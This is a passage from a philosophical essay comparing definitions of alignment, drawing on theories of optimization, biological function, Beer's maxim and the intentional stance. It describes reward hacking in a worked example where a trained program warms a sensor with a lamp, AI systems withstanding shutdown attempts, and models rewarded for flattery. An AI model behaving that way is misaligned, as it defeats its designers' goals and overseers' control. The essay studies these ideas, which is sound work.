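*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that this problem affects most attempts to define alignment as helping people achieve their goals. Human goals are "under-determined and manipulable", and it is very hard to find a principled difference between good ways of changing them, such as counsel or information, and bad ways, such as manipulation or brainwashing. In Flint's terms, people are highly retargetable. A few words can send the walker somewhere else, and she will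 walk there just as persistently. The warning about the bread and the persuader's speech both redirect her, so comparing where she stops doesn't distinguish them.

The walker could say in advance which influences she accepts. She might, for example, let true information change her destination but not flattery. Her permission would stay fixed while her destination changed, which gives the right answer in the bread example. Hard cases remain, such as a helper who tells her only the truths that favour his own plan. She may also change her mind about what she permits.

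### Programs that pursue nothing

Shah defined an "optimizing AI" as a program that solves at least one interesting task, and noticed that this definition is broad enough to include accounting programs. An accountant and her program together tend towards correct accounts, even if the program only adds up columns. He suggested that such programs might be excluded by requiring the combined system to reach its target whatever the human does.

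There is little reason for a definition of alignment to exclude the accounting program. It can be aligned with the accountant without pursuing anything, just as a thermostat can be aligned with a householder. Shah's suggested requirement would do more harm than including such programs, because a system that reaches its target whatever its user does will also reach it when she is trying to stop it. Shah himself worried that as AI systems become more general, they may become able to withstand people's attempts to turn them off, possibly while the systems pursue a task nobody wanted.

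The same worry applies to Flint's definition, because it treats robustness as a benefit. A helper who keeps the walker moving towards the shop through wind and distraction is useful. If he also drags her there after she has decided to go home, he makes convergence more robust in one sense but stops helping her. A defender could answer that the walker alone would have gone home, so dragging her to the shop changes the target set. That answer seems right, but it requires counting her changes of mind as part of the system rather than as disturbances to it.

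Another objection in the discussion concerned programs that calculate the best answer directly instead of repeatedly improving a guess. For example, a program can find the lowest point of a simple curve by solving for where its slope is zero. Most people would call this optimization, but the program doesn't seem to converge on anything. Flint agreed that his definition departs from ordinary usage. He was interested in the ability to correct errors, whatever people call it. If someone corrupts a number during a direct calculation, the error carries through to the answer, whereas a program that repeatedly improves its guess can correct it.

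A forum user, newstorkcity, argued that the one-shot program meets the definition after all. The part of memory that will hold the answer can start with any content and always ends up with the correct answer. The basin is therefore every possible content of that memory, and the target is the correct answer. The objector replied that this would make every deterministic program with an output an optimizing system, and newstorkcity mostly accepted that. Which of them is right depends on whether disturbances may occur only before the program starts or also while it runs, so anyone applying the definition has to specify this.

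Neither view creates much difficulty for the definitions of alignment, because they require only the larger system to converge on its target. Suppose someone works out the walker's best route in one go, gives her a map and leaves. The map helps her get there sooner, even though only she can correct her course.

### Attractors and learning

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed *The ground of optimization* and thought its definition was not especially novel, since it describes systems with attractors. She also found the clause about disturbances redundant, since a system still in its basin after a disturbance will converge anyway. Flint acknowledges the connection with attractors in the essay. *Defining optimization* accepts that even simple attractors count as optimization, and treats agents as the more interesting cases. A definition of alignment can use an old concept if it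 is suitable, so Kosoy's point about novelty is not much of a problem for Shah or Flint.

Her second, more important criticism concerns learning. She thinks agency is optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer any of a class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She says that if we ignore learning, we have to group the risks of AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which also move towards an end state but need very different solutions.

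The walk shows why learning also matters for alignment. Suppose a machine adds 0.2 to the probability that the walker steps to the left. If her target is on the left, the machine raises her chance of stepping toward it from 0.6 to 0.8 and counts as aligned. If her target is on the right, the machine lowers that chance to 0.4, and she will almost certainly never arrive. The machine is aligned in the first case only by luck. A better machine might watch 25 steps and then favor the direction she had taken more often. It would choose correctly about 85% of the time, whichever side her target was on.

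A definition can exclude the lucky machine without mentioning learning by requiring the helper to work for a range of possible targets, given whatever information it would have about each one. Shah and Flint came close to this when they discussed how to tell an object which task to solve. Flint pointed out that an engineer who puts a different destination into a robot's memory for each task is, strictly speaking, adding a different object each time. He proposed judging the rule that turns a goal into an object. By that standard, a map-maker is aligned with his customers if he can draw a correct map for any destination, but not if he always hands out the same map.

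### How small the target has to be

Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin. This excludes a capped bottle of water, because the water only stays where it already was. He considers the universe as a whole an extremely weak optimizing system at best, because it moves towards maximum disorder and nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to that. In the discussion, he suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the sizes of the two sets.

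The sizes depend on which variables the observer includes. One commenter pointed out that anyone can make a basin look larger by adding irrelevant variables that the system always resets to zero. For example, the walker might carry a notepad and wipe it clean at every step. If any of a million texts could have been on the notepad when she started, including it multiplies the number of starting configurations by a million and leaves the number of final ones the same. She would then appear to be a much stronger optimizer, though the notepad has nothing to do with her walk. Comparing sizes also works poorly on an endless line, where a target of one position and a target of seven are both a vanishing fraction of the whole, though the second is easier to reach.

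This problem is more serious for measuring optimization than for defining alignment. If the user supplies the target, nobody has to decide whether it is small enough for reaching it to be impressive. The comparison with and without the helper already handles the useless target that contains every position on the line. The walker meets that target wherever she is, so no helper can get her there faster.

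A target set can also be too crude, since it treats a walker who stops one step short the same as one who never set out. Kosoy and several commenters would replace it with a utility function, which would also cover goals with no end point, such as travelling as fast as possible. Flint objected that some utility function fits any system, but here the function has to represent what a particular user wants.

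### Who does the wanting

Flint's definition can apply without a user, or anyone who wants anything. Fertiliser makes a tree reach full size sooner without changing what a fully grown tree is, so it is aligned with the tree's growth. By the same reasoning, a crowded train is aligned with the spread of an epidemic. This is coherent, but it defines alignment relative to whatever state the larger system was already tending towards.

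Defining a helper's alignment with a *person* normally requires saying what she wants. Shah's definition does this explicitly. Flint's begins with a human who is "trying to get something done", language that Christiano used about the assistant rather than the person it helps. Both definitions assume that the person has intentions, though neither assumes that the helper does.

One could try to remove her intentions from the definition too, by using only the target set she tends towards. But suppose a gambler wants to win back his savings, and his habits will ruin him in a year. A betting app that ruins him in a month would count as aligned with him, because it brings him to the same target set twelve times as fast.

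## Alignment as performing a function

On some definitions, a system is aligned with a target if its function is to bring the target about and it is able to do so. It is misaligned if it has that function but is defective. A failing heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood even though it is heading towards a standstill, so a thing's function can differ from the state it tends towards. Anyone who wants to define alignment this way without assuming a mind has to explain where a heart gets its function, since nobody designed it.

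### Wright's definition and the leaking hose

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have them, so it is only a side effect.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with insisting that a function differs from a lucky benefit. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, gives the example of Bertrand Russell, who once moved to the smoking section of a plane so he could smoke. The plane crashed, and the passengers in the non-smoking section died. Smoking saved Russell's life, but that was not why he smoked, and saving him was not the function of his smoking.

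Wright's definition doesn't specify what kind of "because" it requires, since it was meant to cover organs, tools, and even the biology of people who believe that God made the animals. This makes it too broad. Boorse, in *Wright on functions* (1976), imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose that carries chlorine gas. Before he can mend it, he breathes in the gas and falls unconscious. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. By Wright's definition, the leak has the function of releasing gas, and it would be aligned with a target of keeping the scientist unconscious.

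Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one. Without the larger rock's weight, the small one would wash away, so holding up the larger rock would be the small rock's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a man who grips a live electric pole and can't let go because of the current. Wright conceded in 2010 that, by his definition, the function of the man's grip was to let electricity run through him. He then added a requirement that the effect be good, which in biology means it helps the organism survive and reproduce.

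### Proper functions

Ruth Millikan's theory of *proper functions*, published in 1984, excludes the leak without asking whether its effects are good. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, says that, very roughly, a thing has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of something that has F as its own function and normally gets F done by making things of this kind.

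The leak has no proper function, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that knocked scientists out, and nothing with the function of knocking them out produced it. A heart meets the first condition, because the hearts of an animal's ancestors pumped blood, which helped spread the genes that build hearts. When something has a function because of what produced it, Millikan calls the function *derived*. Even something entirely new, such as a can opener that works on an untried principle, can have a derived function.

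On this theory, a thing can have a function that it is unable to perform. A can opener may fail to open a can no matter how hard it is forced, and a diseased heart may be unable to pump, but each is still a can opener or a heart because of where it came from. Resemblance isn't enough to give a thing a function, so a piece of driftwood shaped exactly like an oar is not an oar. Failure can even be common. Capraru repeats Millikan's example of sperm, which exist because earlier sperm fertilised eggs, although most sperm never fertilise one.

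A definition of alignment based on Millikan's theory would say that a system is aligned with a target if bringing about the target is its proper function and it can do so under normal conditions. The definition mentions normal conditions because anything fails in bad enough ones. A desk lamp, for example, gives no light under water. Millikan argues that "normal" can't mean average. If someone threw every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and Amos's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. "Normal" can't mean ideal either, because an ideal world for Amos has no cats. She argues that normal conditions depend on history, particularly on the conditions in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them survive.

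This definition works well for the two faulty thermostats. Thermostats have kept rooms warm in houses with working heaters, so a dead heater is an abnormal condition and the first thermostat is still aligned. The thermostat with reversed wiring can't warm a cold room even under normal conditions, so it is malfunctioning. The stopped clock is also malfunctioning, even at ten past four. The ball in the bowl has no function unless someone put it there for a purpose.

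But whether the reversed wiring counts as a malfunction depends on why the wires were crossed. If an electrician crossed them by mistake, the thermostat is defective. If he crossed them to annoy the householder, the thermostat's derived function is to keep her cold, and it performs this function well. She would probably call it misaligned in either case, but a definition that equates misalignment with malfunction covers only the first. To cover the second, it would also have to count a system as misaligned with a target when the system's function conflicts with that target.

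### Whether a standard needs a mind

Some philosophers doubt that history can set a standard. In *Normativity without Artifice*, Bauer (2007) tries to show that there are standards in nature, but first sets out the case against them. Paul Sheldon Davies holds that design requires a designer, and therefore that intentions fix the functions of artefacts but nothing fixes the functions of hearts. William James similarly argued in 1890 that survival becomes a goal only when an observer treats it as one, and that an animal's organs have no preference about whether the animal lives.

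Bauer adds that the standards people follow affect what they do, whereas a standard based on a history of selection seems to have no effect. A lineage would survive or die out just the same if there were no standard for its members to meet. Selection does explain which effects matter, but that isn't enough to give something a purpose. The Moon's gravity, unlike its magnetic field, helps explain the tides, but nobody concludes that the purpose of the Moon's gravity is to make tides.

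Capraru replies that "norm" here means something weaker than James had in mind. Following Millikan, he uses it for any measure that a thing can depart from, even a numerical average. Calling something a norm in this sense doesn't imply that anything ought to meet it. For example, a landmine that doesn't explode has failed to perform its function, but hardly anyone wishes it had exploded. The weaker kind of norm is enough for a definition of alignment, because the definition only has to specify what counts as failure, and people can decide which failures to regret. Davies could accept this and still deny that "function" is the right word.

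### Causal roles

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins argues that scientists usually mention a heart's function to explain how the circulatory system can carry food and oxygen round the body, rather than why hearts exist. He compares this to explaining how an assembly line makes its product. Each worker can do a simple task, and together they make the product by doing these tasks in the right order. A worker may be able to do many other things, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain what the line can do.

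More exactly, suppose an analysis *A* explains how a system *s* is able to do something. Then the function of a part *x* in *s*, relative to *A*, is to do φ if

1. *x* is capable of doing φ in *s*, and
2. *A* explains what *s* is able to do partly by mentioning that *x* can do φ.

For Cummins, a thing's function doesn't depend on its history. In one of his examples, a stone fragment fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. A visitor who says that it tells the time is right about its function, even though this doesn't explain why the stone is there.

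Under the corresponding definition, a part is aligned with a target if a larger system can reach the target and an adequate analysis explains this ability partly by what the part can do. A thermostat is aligned with a room at 20°C because an explanation of how the house stays warm has to include the thermostat's switching. Shah's and Flint's definitions also depend on a helper's place in a larger system, but this one excludes the pebble in the walker's pocket without requiring any measurement, because the pebble plays no part in explaining how she reaches the shop.

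Cummins's theory gives functions to a great many things. Millikan points out that it gives clouds the function of making rain when we are explaining how the soil stays moist, though clouds aren't for anything. One could also explain the noise of the circulatory system by the noise of the heart. Cummins replies that such an analysis is hardly worth giving, because the part makes much the same noise as the whole. He finds an analysis more interesting if the parts do simple things, the whole does something sophisticated and the organisation of the parts accounts for the difference, though he admits that this is a matter of degree. The clouds are less of a problem for alignment, where someone has already chosen a target. A farmer who wants moist soil can say that the clouds are aligned with her target without believing that they have a purpose.

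Malfunction is harder to explain with Cummins's definition, which requires a part to be capable of performing its function. Under that definition, a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, so its failure to pump isn't a malfunction. Godfrey-Smith suggests comparing the part with others of its type. If other hearts pump, and their pumping helps explain how blood circulates, then a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning.

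Millikan thinks this kind of answer leaves out the hard part, which is explaining why the broken heart belongs to the type. She asks exactly which properties a broken can opener must share with working ones to count as a can opener, and thinks the question absurd. The comparison also fails if every member of the type has the same fault. A company may run thousands of copies of one trained model. If the fault is in the model's *weights* (the numbers that training produced), every copy has it and none is worse than the others.

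### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, who is identical to Davidson molecule for molecule but formed by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors, and nothing with a function produced him. On Millikan's theory, the heart-like thing in his chest therefore doesn't have the function of pumping blood, and stopping wouldn't make it defective. On Cummins's theory, it has the same function as Davidson's heart because it plays the same part in keeping blood moving.

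Many people find Millikan's verdict hard to believe. She accepts this and compares the case to fool's gold, which people have mistaken for gold even though they knew what "gold" means. She wants to identify what functions are, as chemists did when they found that water is H₂O, rather than describe what people have in mind when they use the word "function". In the real world, nothing nearly as complicated as a person has appeared without the right kind of history. The right abilities are therefore a reliable sign of a proper function, but they aren't what gives something that function, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

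This reply is better suited to biology than to alignment. Suppose a thermostat forms by accident, and a householder finds it and mounts it on her wall. It keeps her room at 20°C as well as any other thermostat would. On the historical definition, it has no function at first and so is neither aligned nor misaligned, though her decision to use it might give it one. Telling her that it only looks aligned would give her no reason to take it down.

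| Device | Millikan: proper function | Cummins: causal role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat with a dead heater | Aligned, since it works and the conditions are abnormal | Aligned only relative to a house with a working heater |
| Thermostat wired backwards by mistake | Malfunctioning | Malfunctioning, if one compares it with other thermostats |
| Ball in a bowl | No function | A function only within some larger system |
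| Thermostat formed by accident | No function | Aligned once someone installs it |

In a less fanciful version of the problem, one company trains an AI model by rewarding honest answers, and another trains one by rewarding answers that users like. Suppose that by a very unlikely coincidence, the two models end up with the same weights. If a user asks a question with an unwelcome answer, both models give the honest one. On a historical view, the first model is performing its function and the second is failing to. But the models will respond identically to every question, so the distinction doesn't help someone who only wants to know what they will do. In practice, a model's history is still useful as evidence about what it will do.

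### What a trained model is for

Training, like natural selection, keeps what has worked. Suppose an engineer trains a program to heat a room. The program controls a radiator and, because of an oversight, a small lamp next to the temperature sensor. It earns one point for every minute the sensor reads 20°C. It loses half a point for every minute it runs the radiator and a hundredth of a point for every minute it runs the lamp. Keeping the sensor at 20°C for an hour therefore earns 60 − 30 = 30 points with the radiator and 60 − 0.6 = 59.4 with the lamp. Training strengthens whichever behavior scores higher, so the program ends up warming the sensor with the lamp while the room stays cold.

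AI researchers call this *reward hacking* and usually treat it as a clear case of misalignment. But if training gives functions in the way that evolution does, the program is performing its function. It uses the lamp because doing so made the sensor read 20°C with little energy. The flaw in the scoring doesn't change this, since only what actually earned the points explains why the program has the habit.

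The program's function is to warm the sensor, not to earn points as such. In Karen Neander's version of the theory, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organ's function is to do whatever organs of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the animal's ancestors. A heart's function is thus to pump blood, and pumping became its function because it contributed to fitness. Similarly, warming the sensor became the program's function because it earned points.

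Training may not give functions in this way. Millikan's first condition requires copies, but most training gradually adjusts one set of weights. Godfrey-Smith discusses the same difficulty in the work of Fred Dretske, who holds that a state of an animal's brain can acquire a function during the animal's life. If learning makes the state cause a movement because the state indicates, say, that food is near, then indicating food becomes its function. This fits Wright's definition, but the state is hard to see as one of a line of copies. Justin Garson proposes a looser idea of selection, in which keeping some things and discarding others counts even if nothing is copied. By his standard, training does select, and the habits that survive it have functions.

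Someone who thinks that proper functions require copying can point to what happens after training, when the company makes many copies of the finished model. The company keeps making them because earlier copies did something that it or its customers valued. If customers stayed because the model flattered them, flattery may be one of its proper functions, even if the company advertises the model for something else.

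Functions can also change. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that earlier birds used for flying, but flying is no longer their function. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts an effect as a trait's function only if it has maintained the trait during recent selection. Similarly, developers first train language models to predict text and later reward them for answers that people prefer. If only recent selection counts, a habit that persisted through the later stage because it improved people's ratings has the function of improving those ratings, even if it first arose because it helped predict text.

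New conditions after training create another problem. Suppose there had been no lamp during training, so the program learned to use the radiator. Warming the room and warming the sensor then always went together, so it is unclear which was the function, a problem philosophers call the indeterminacy of functions. The householder later puts a lamp near the sensor, and the radiator switches off while the room is still cold. Even if the function was to warm the room, the program isn't malfunctioning, because a lamp beside the sensor is an abnormal condition. A definition that excuses every failure under abnormal conditions is therefore lenient about goal misgeneralization.

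### Bringing the designers back

The obvious reply to the lamp example is that the program is for warming the room, because that is what the engineer wanted. Exploiting the flaw is then a malfunction, which is the answer most people want. But this definition still depends on an intention, even though it is the designer's and not the program's.

Millikan's second condition gives a more careful version of the reply. If the training procedure's function is to keep rooms warm by producing programs that warm them, then the program has a derived function of warming the room, even if it has never warmed one. Millikan emphasises that producers working under abnormal conditions sometimes make things that can't perform their derived functions. A faulty scoring rule would be such a condition, and the program would be a defective product.

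But the procedure itself needs a function, and the easiest explanation is that the engineer wrote it to get warm rooms. Millikan wouldn't see this as a problem, because she thinks intentions have proper functions too. In her view, an intention to warm a room has the function of warming it, and this depends on the history of the person's mind. The theory would then explain intentions instead of assuming them. Someone who rejects her account of the mind is left with a definition that relies on the engineer's intention.

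One could leave out the engineer's intention by looking at why engineers keep copying the training procedure. If they reuse it because earlier programs warmed rooms, then warming rooms may be its function, whatever any engineer had in mind. But if buyers only looked at the number on the sensor's display, then the procedure spread because its programs produced the right number, which the lamp trick does perfectly.

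The program can have several of these functions at once. Its habit of using the lamp has the function of warming the sensor, while the program as a whole has the derived function of warming the room. A definition of alignment has to say which function counts, and the natural choice is the one that matches what the designer or the householder wanted. The function then adds little to the definition, because knowing what the householder wants is enough to see that the program isn't providing it. Functions are still useful for excusing failures under abnormal conditions, as in the case of the dead heater.

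### Humans and genetic fitness

AI researchers often use human evolution as an analogy for AI training. Christiano remarks that people mostly pursue things other than reproductive fitness. This is compatible with a functional account, which concerns what people's organs and drives are for. For example, the function of a woman's womb is to carry children even if she doesn't want any.

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares put the point more strongly. Selecting apes for *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how well a creature spreads its genes, including through its relatives, didn't produce humans who try to maximize it. Human intelligence worked in many new situations, such as building rockets, but what people want became a poorer match for what spreads their genes, as their use of contraception shows. Soares expects something similar from AI systems, whose abilities may suddenly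 begin to work in a much wider range of situations while their alignment does not.

Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that evolution had succeeded in aligning humans, judging by the number of copies of human genes. A few million people lived at the end of the last ice age and more than eight billion do now, which is extraordinary for a large ape. Contraception has slowed this growth, but by this measure the misalignment is slight in comparison.

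Soares and Cannell hardly disagree about the facts. They apply different tests, and further tests are possible.

| What it takes for humans to be aligned with fitness | Result |
| --- | --- |
| People want to spread their genes, and act on it | Failure |
| People have as many surviving descendants as they could | Failure |
| Human genes have become much more common | Success so far |
| Human organs and drives can do what earlier ones did to spread genes, under similar conditions | Mostly success |

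Soares's test is close to intent alignment, and Cannell's is a form of outcome alignment applied to the whole species. The test in the last row, which comes from Millikan, counts contraception as an abnormal condition, so nothing is wrong with a couple who use it, just as nothing is wrong with a thermostat when the heater is dead. The example doesn't settle which test is right. The householder wanted a warm room, but evolution didn't want anything, so there is no principal to ask what she meant.

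The growth in population could still have been luck. Godfrey-Smith discusses fruit flies that grow up smaller in hot places because of how their bodies work. Larger flies keep their moisture better. In part of the Middle East the hot places are humid, so the flies are large in the dry places, where they need to be. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same chemistry makes the flies small where they should be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that the chemistry has the function of adjusting the flies' size to the moisture, even where it happens to do so, because the chemistry is an unavoidable result of how the flies are built.

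Human wants are not quite like this, since sexual desire and love of children presumably exist because they helped to spread genes. But their effect on fitness also depends on conditions. Farming and medicine let people who wanted food, sex and healthy children raise large families. In South Korea today, people with much the same wants have fewer than one child per woman. This supports Soares's worry that a match between wants and fitness can weaken when conditions change. Cannell's supporters can reply that the human population is still enormous and that a system can succeed without being perfectly aligned. If the argument is meant to predict what AI systems will do, the present size of the population isn't enough evidence, because Soares is talking about what happens after a system becomes much more capable. If people one day moved their minds into computers and gave up their bodies, Cannell's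 count could fall to zero.

### Designers, users and moose heads

A designer's intention may not settle what an artefact is for, because people find new uses for things. Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, describes a stuffed moose head in his study that is functioning as a hat rack. He says that holding hats is the function of his hat rack, but not *the* function of the moose head. Cummins gives more weight to regular use. He says that if he always uses a certain stone to sharpen his knives, then sharpening knives is its function.

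A purely designer-based account has trouble with aspirin, which its makers sold for pain but doctors now also prescribe to prevent blood clots. A purely user-based account lets things gain functions too easily. If a tenant hangs his keys on a thermostat, it would be odd to call the thermostat defective when the keys fall off.

The philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas try to take account of both sides. They start from a *use plan*, a series of actions that someone can carry out with an object to reach a goal. Setting the dial in the evening and leaving it alone until morning is a use plan for a thermostat. Roughly, an object has a function relative to a plan if people have good reason to believe that it can do the job and that the plan works partly because it can. The people who developed the plan must also have chosen the object for this ability and told others about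 the plan. Professional designers develop most use plans, but users can develop them too. Doctors can thus give aspirin a new function by testing it and telling other doctors, but the tenant who tells nobody about his keys hasn't given the thermostat a new function. A broken thermostat can also have a function, since people can have good reason to believe that it works even when it doesn't.

Whether an AI model performs its function often depends on whether its designers or its users determine that function. Suppose a company intends its model to answer customers' questions about their bills, but a lonely customer talks to it every night for companionship. If the model politely returns to the subject of bills, it performs the company's function but not the customer's. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, each of these functions belongs to a different plan, and the customer's may not yet count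 because he has neither tested it nor shared it. All three accounts assume a good deal about the minds of the people around the model, though nothing about the model's own mind. Houkes and Vermaas assume the most, since they require beliefs, reasons and communication as well as intentions.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, held that "the purpose of a system is what it does", not what its designers intended. He thought it pointless to claim that a system is for something it constantly fails to do. When his car broke down, he had to wait while the manufacturer moved spare parts from one garage to another. The company may have seen this arrangement as a way to tie up less money in parts, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He accepted that such purposes come from the observer.

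The writer Scott Alexander objected in 2025 that the maxim is obviously false if taken literally. It would imply that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, or that New York runs its buses to emit carbon dioxide. People who ask what a hospital is for want to know what it is trying to achieve, and it may fall short because the job is hard.

Beer's word "constantly" helps a little, since a hospital that cures most of its patients isn't constantly failing. But something can fail every time and still have a purpose. Bauer mentions the apparatus Samuel Langley built to launch his early aircraft, the Aerodrome. The apparatus was physically incapable of providing the lift the aircraft needed. The maxim therefore implies that its purpose was to not launch aircraft, even though it was a launcher.

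Taken literally, Beer's maxim rules out malfunction, since even the thermostat with reversed wiring does what it does, but a system can still be misaligned with a target that someone else supplies. If a factory's managers declare that they put safety before everything, and workers are injured every week, a follower of Beer will say that safety isn't the factory's purpose. This accuses the managers of running a factory that is misaligned with their declared goal. The accusation requires only comparing what the factory does with what its managers said, which is the same comparison used in a purely behavioural definition. Calling the injuries the factory's *purpose* adds only a suggestion that someone wanted them.

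Wright's definition makes the maxim more plausible by limiting a system's purpose to the part of what it does that explains why it is still there. New York keeps its buses because they carry passengers, and would presumably keep them if they produced no emissions. A hospital receives money because it cures people, not because a third of its patients die. A system's purpose can still differ from its official one. Suppose a government scheme to retrain the unemployed has trained almost nobody in ten years, and a minister renews it because it employs several hundred voters in her constituency. The scheme's purpose is then to provide those jobs, so it is misaligned with its official target even though it isn't malfunctioning. To establish this, someone would have to find out why the minister renews the budget, which can't be inferred from the scheme's results alone.

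## Alignment as behaviour that a goal predicts well

Someone who can't find out why the minister renews the scheme can still try to predict what the scheme will do next. She may correctly predict where it opens offices and whom it hires if she supposes that it aims to provide jobs in the constituency, but get both wrong if she supposes that it aims to retrain people. This suggests another definition, on which a system is aligned with a target if one can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it pursues the target. These predictions can be accurate even if nothing inside the system corresponds to an aim.

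### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict their computers. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on an AI safety forum, quotes Dennett's instructions for doing this, which are to work out which beliefs and desires the thing ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

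Dennett calls an object an intentional system if this method succeeds. Success is a pragmatic matter and doesn't depend on whether the object "really has beliefs, intentions, and so forth" (Dennett, quoted in Stich 2011, *Dennett on Intentional Systems*). Lancaster University's course page *The Intentional Stance* adds that the method should be the most efficient way to predict the object, and that good chess computers qualify. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves by asking what a strong player would do in its position, without knowing anything about its circuits. Holders of the view say that they attribute goals without presupposing inner intentions, because they are recommending a method of prediction, and its only test is whether the predictions come true.

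The efficiency requirement excludes stones. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that maps each position straight to a move, without looking ahead, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. The thermostat is on the borderline, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

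The philosopher Jonathan Bennett looks for more than simplicity. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. Its physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that unites these food-seeking movements and distinguishes them from its other movements, but the goal of getting food does both. The thermostat's responses, by contrast, all involve the same metal strip bending, so the mechanism already explains what they have in common.

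### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if one describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if one describes it by the utility function that it optimizes. Any system can be described either way, so they ask which kind of description makes its observed behaviour more probable. They start by giving the two kinds equal probability. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

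$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here *M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the behaviour, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. In the device descriptions, it reacted to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it.

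| What the triangle did | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, almost certainly |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent, almost certainly |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device, almost certainly |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, 92% |

In another trial, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned to another. The observer classified it as an agent if the hypotheses allowed agents to change goals occasionally, and as a device otherwise. The verdict therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition relative because it takes account of the observer's biases and background knowledge.

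The same calculation gives a probability to each particular goal, so one could call the triangle aligned with its owner's target if it is probably an agent with that target as its goal. But this definition would make a thermostat a doubtful case even when it keeps the house as warm as its owner wants, because a mechanical rule describes it just as well. Whether a goal is the best way to predict a system matters for deciding if the system is an agent, but seems to matter less for deciding if it is aligned.

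*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two other problems. If a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, the device description is already so short that no goal can improve on it. The calculation also uses only what the system actually did, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe counts as behaving optimally for stopping the water.

### What the system would do if the world worked differently

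Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. This definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but it slips and goes the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

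$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time. Choosing right then gives it a chance of 0.3 and choosing left gives 0.7. A mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left, provided it is aware of the change.

Kenton and colleagues require little for something to count as "aware", though the word sounds like a mental term. The mouse can become aware of the change by going through the experiment many times and learning from the results. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts the definition, calls it functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what the system does and not what its experience is like.

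The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn on the cooler when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by trial and error. Once training ends, the program's policy is fixed, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world.

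A definition of alignment that required adaptation would therefore often apply to the maker instead of the product. The definition would depend on intentions again if the maker is an engineer, but it need not if the maker is an automatic training process, which can adapt to the world it runs in without anyone intending the result.

Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for identifying agents and their objectives from experiments of this kind. They apply it to a human and a robot that have the same utility function, although only the human knows what her preferences are. The procedure treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent, so it can't yet be used to distinguish a perfectly aligned assistant from its principal. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake, which arises because the example breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope to correct it.

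Adaptation also doesn't show whether a system is working for a target or against it. On the slippery ice, a mouse that avoids cheese would change direction as reliably as one that wants it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

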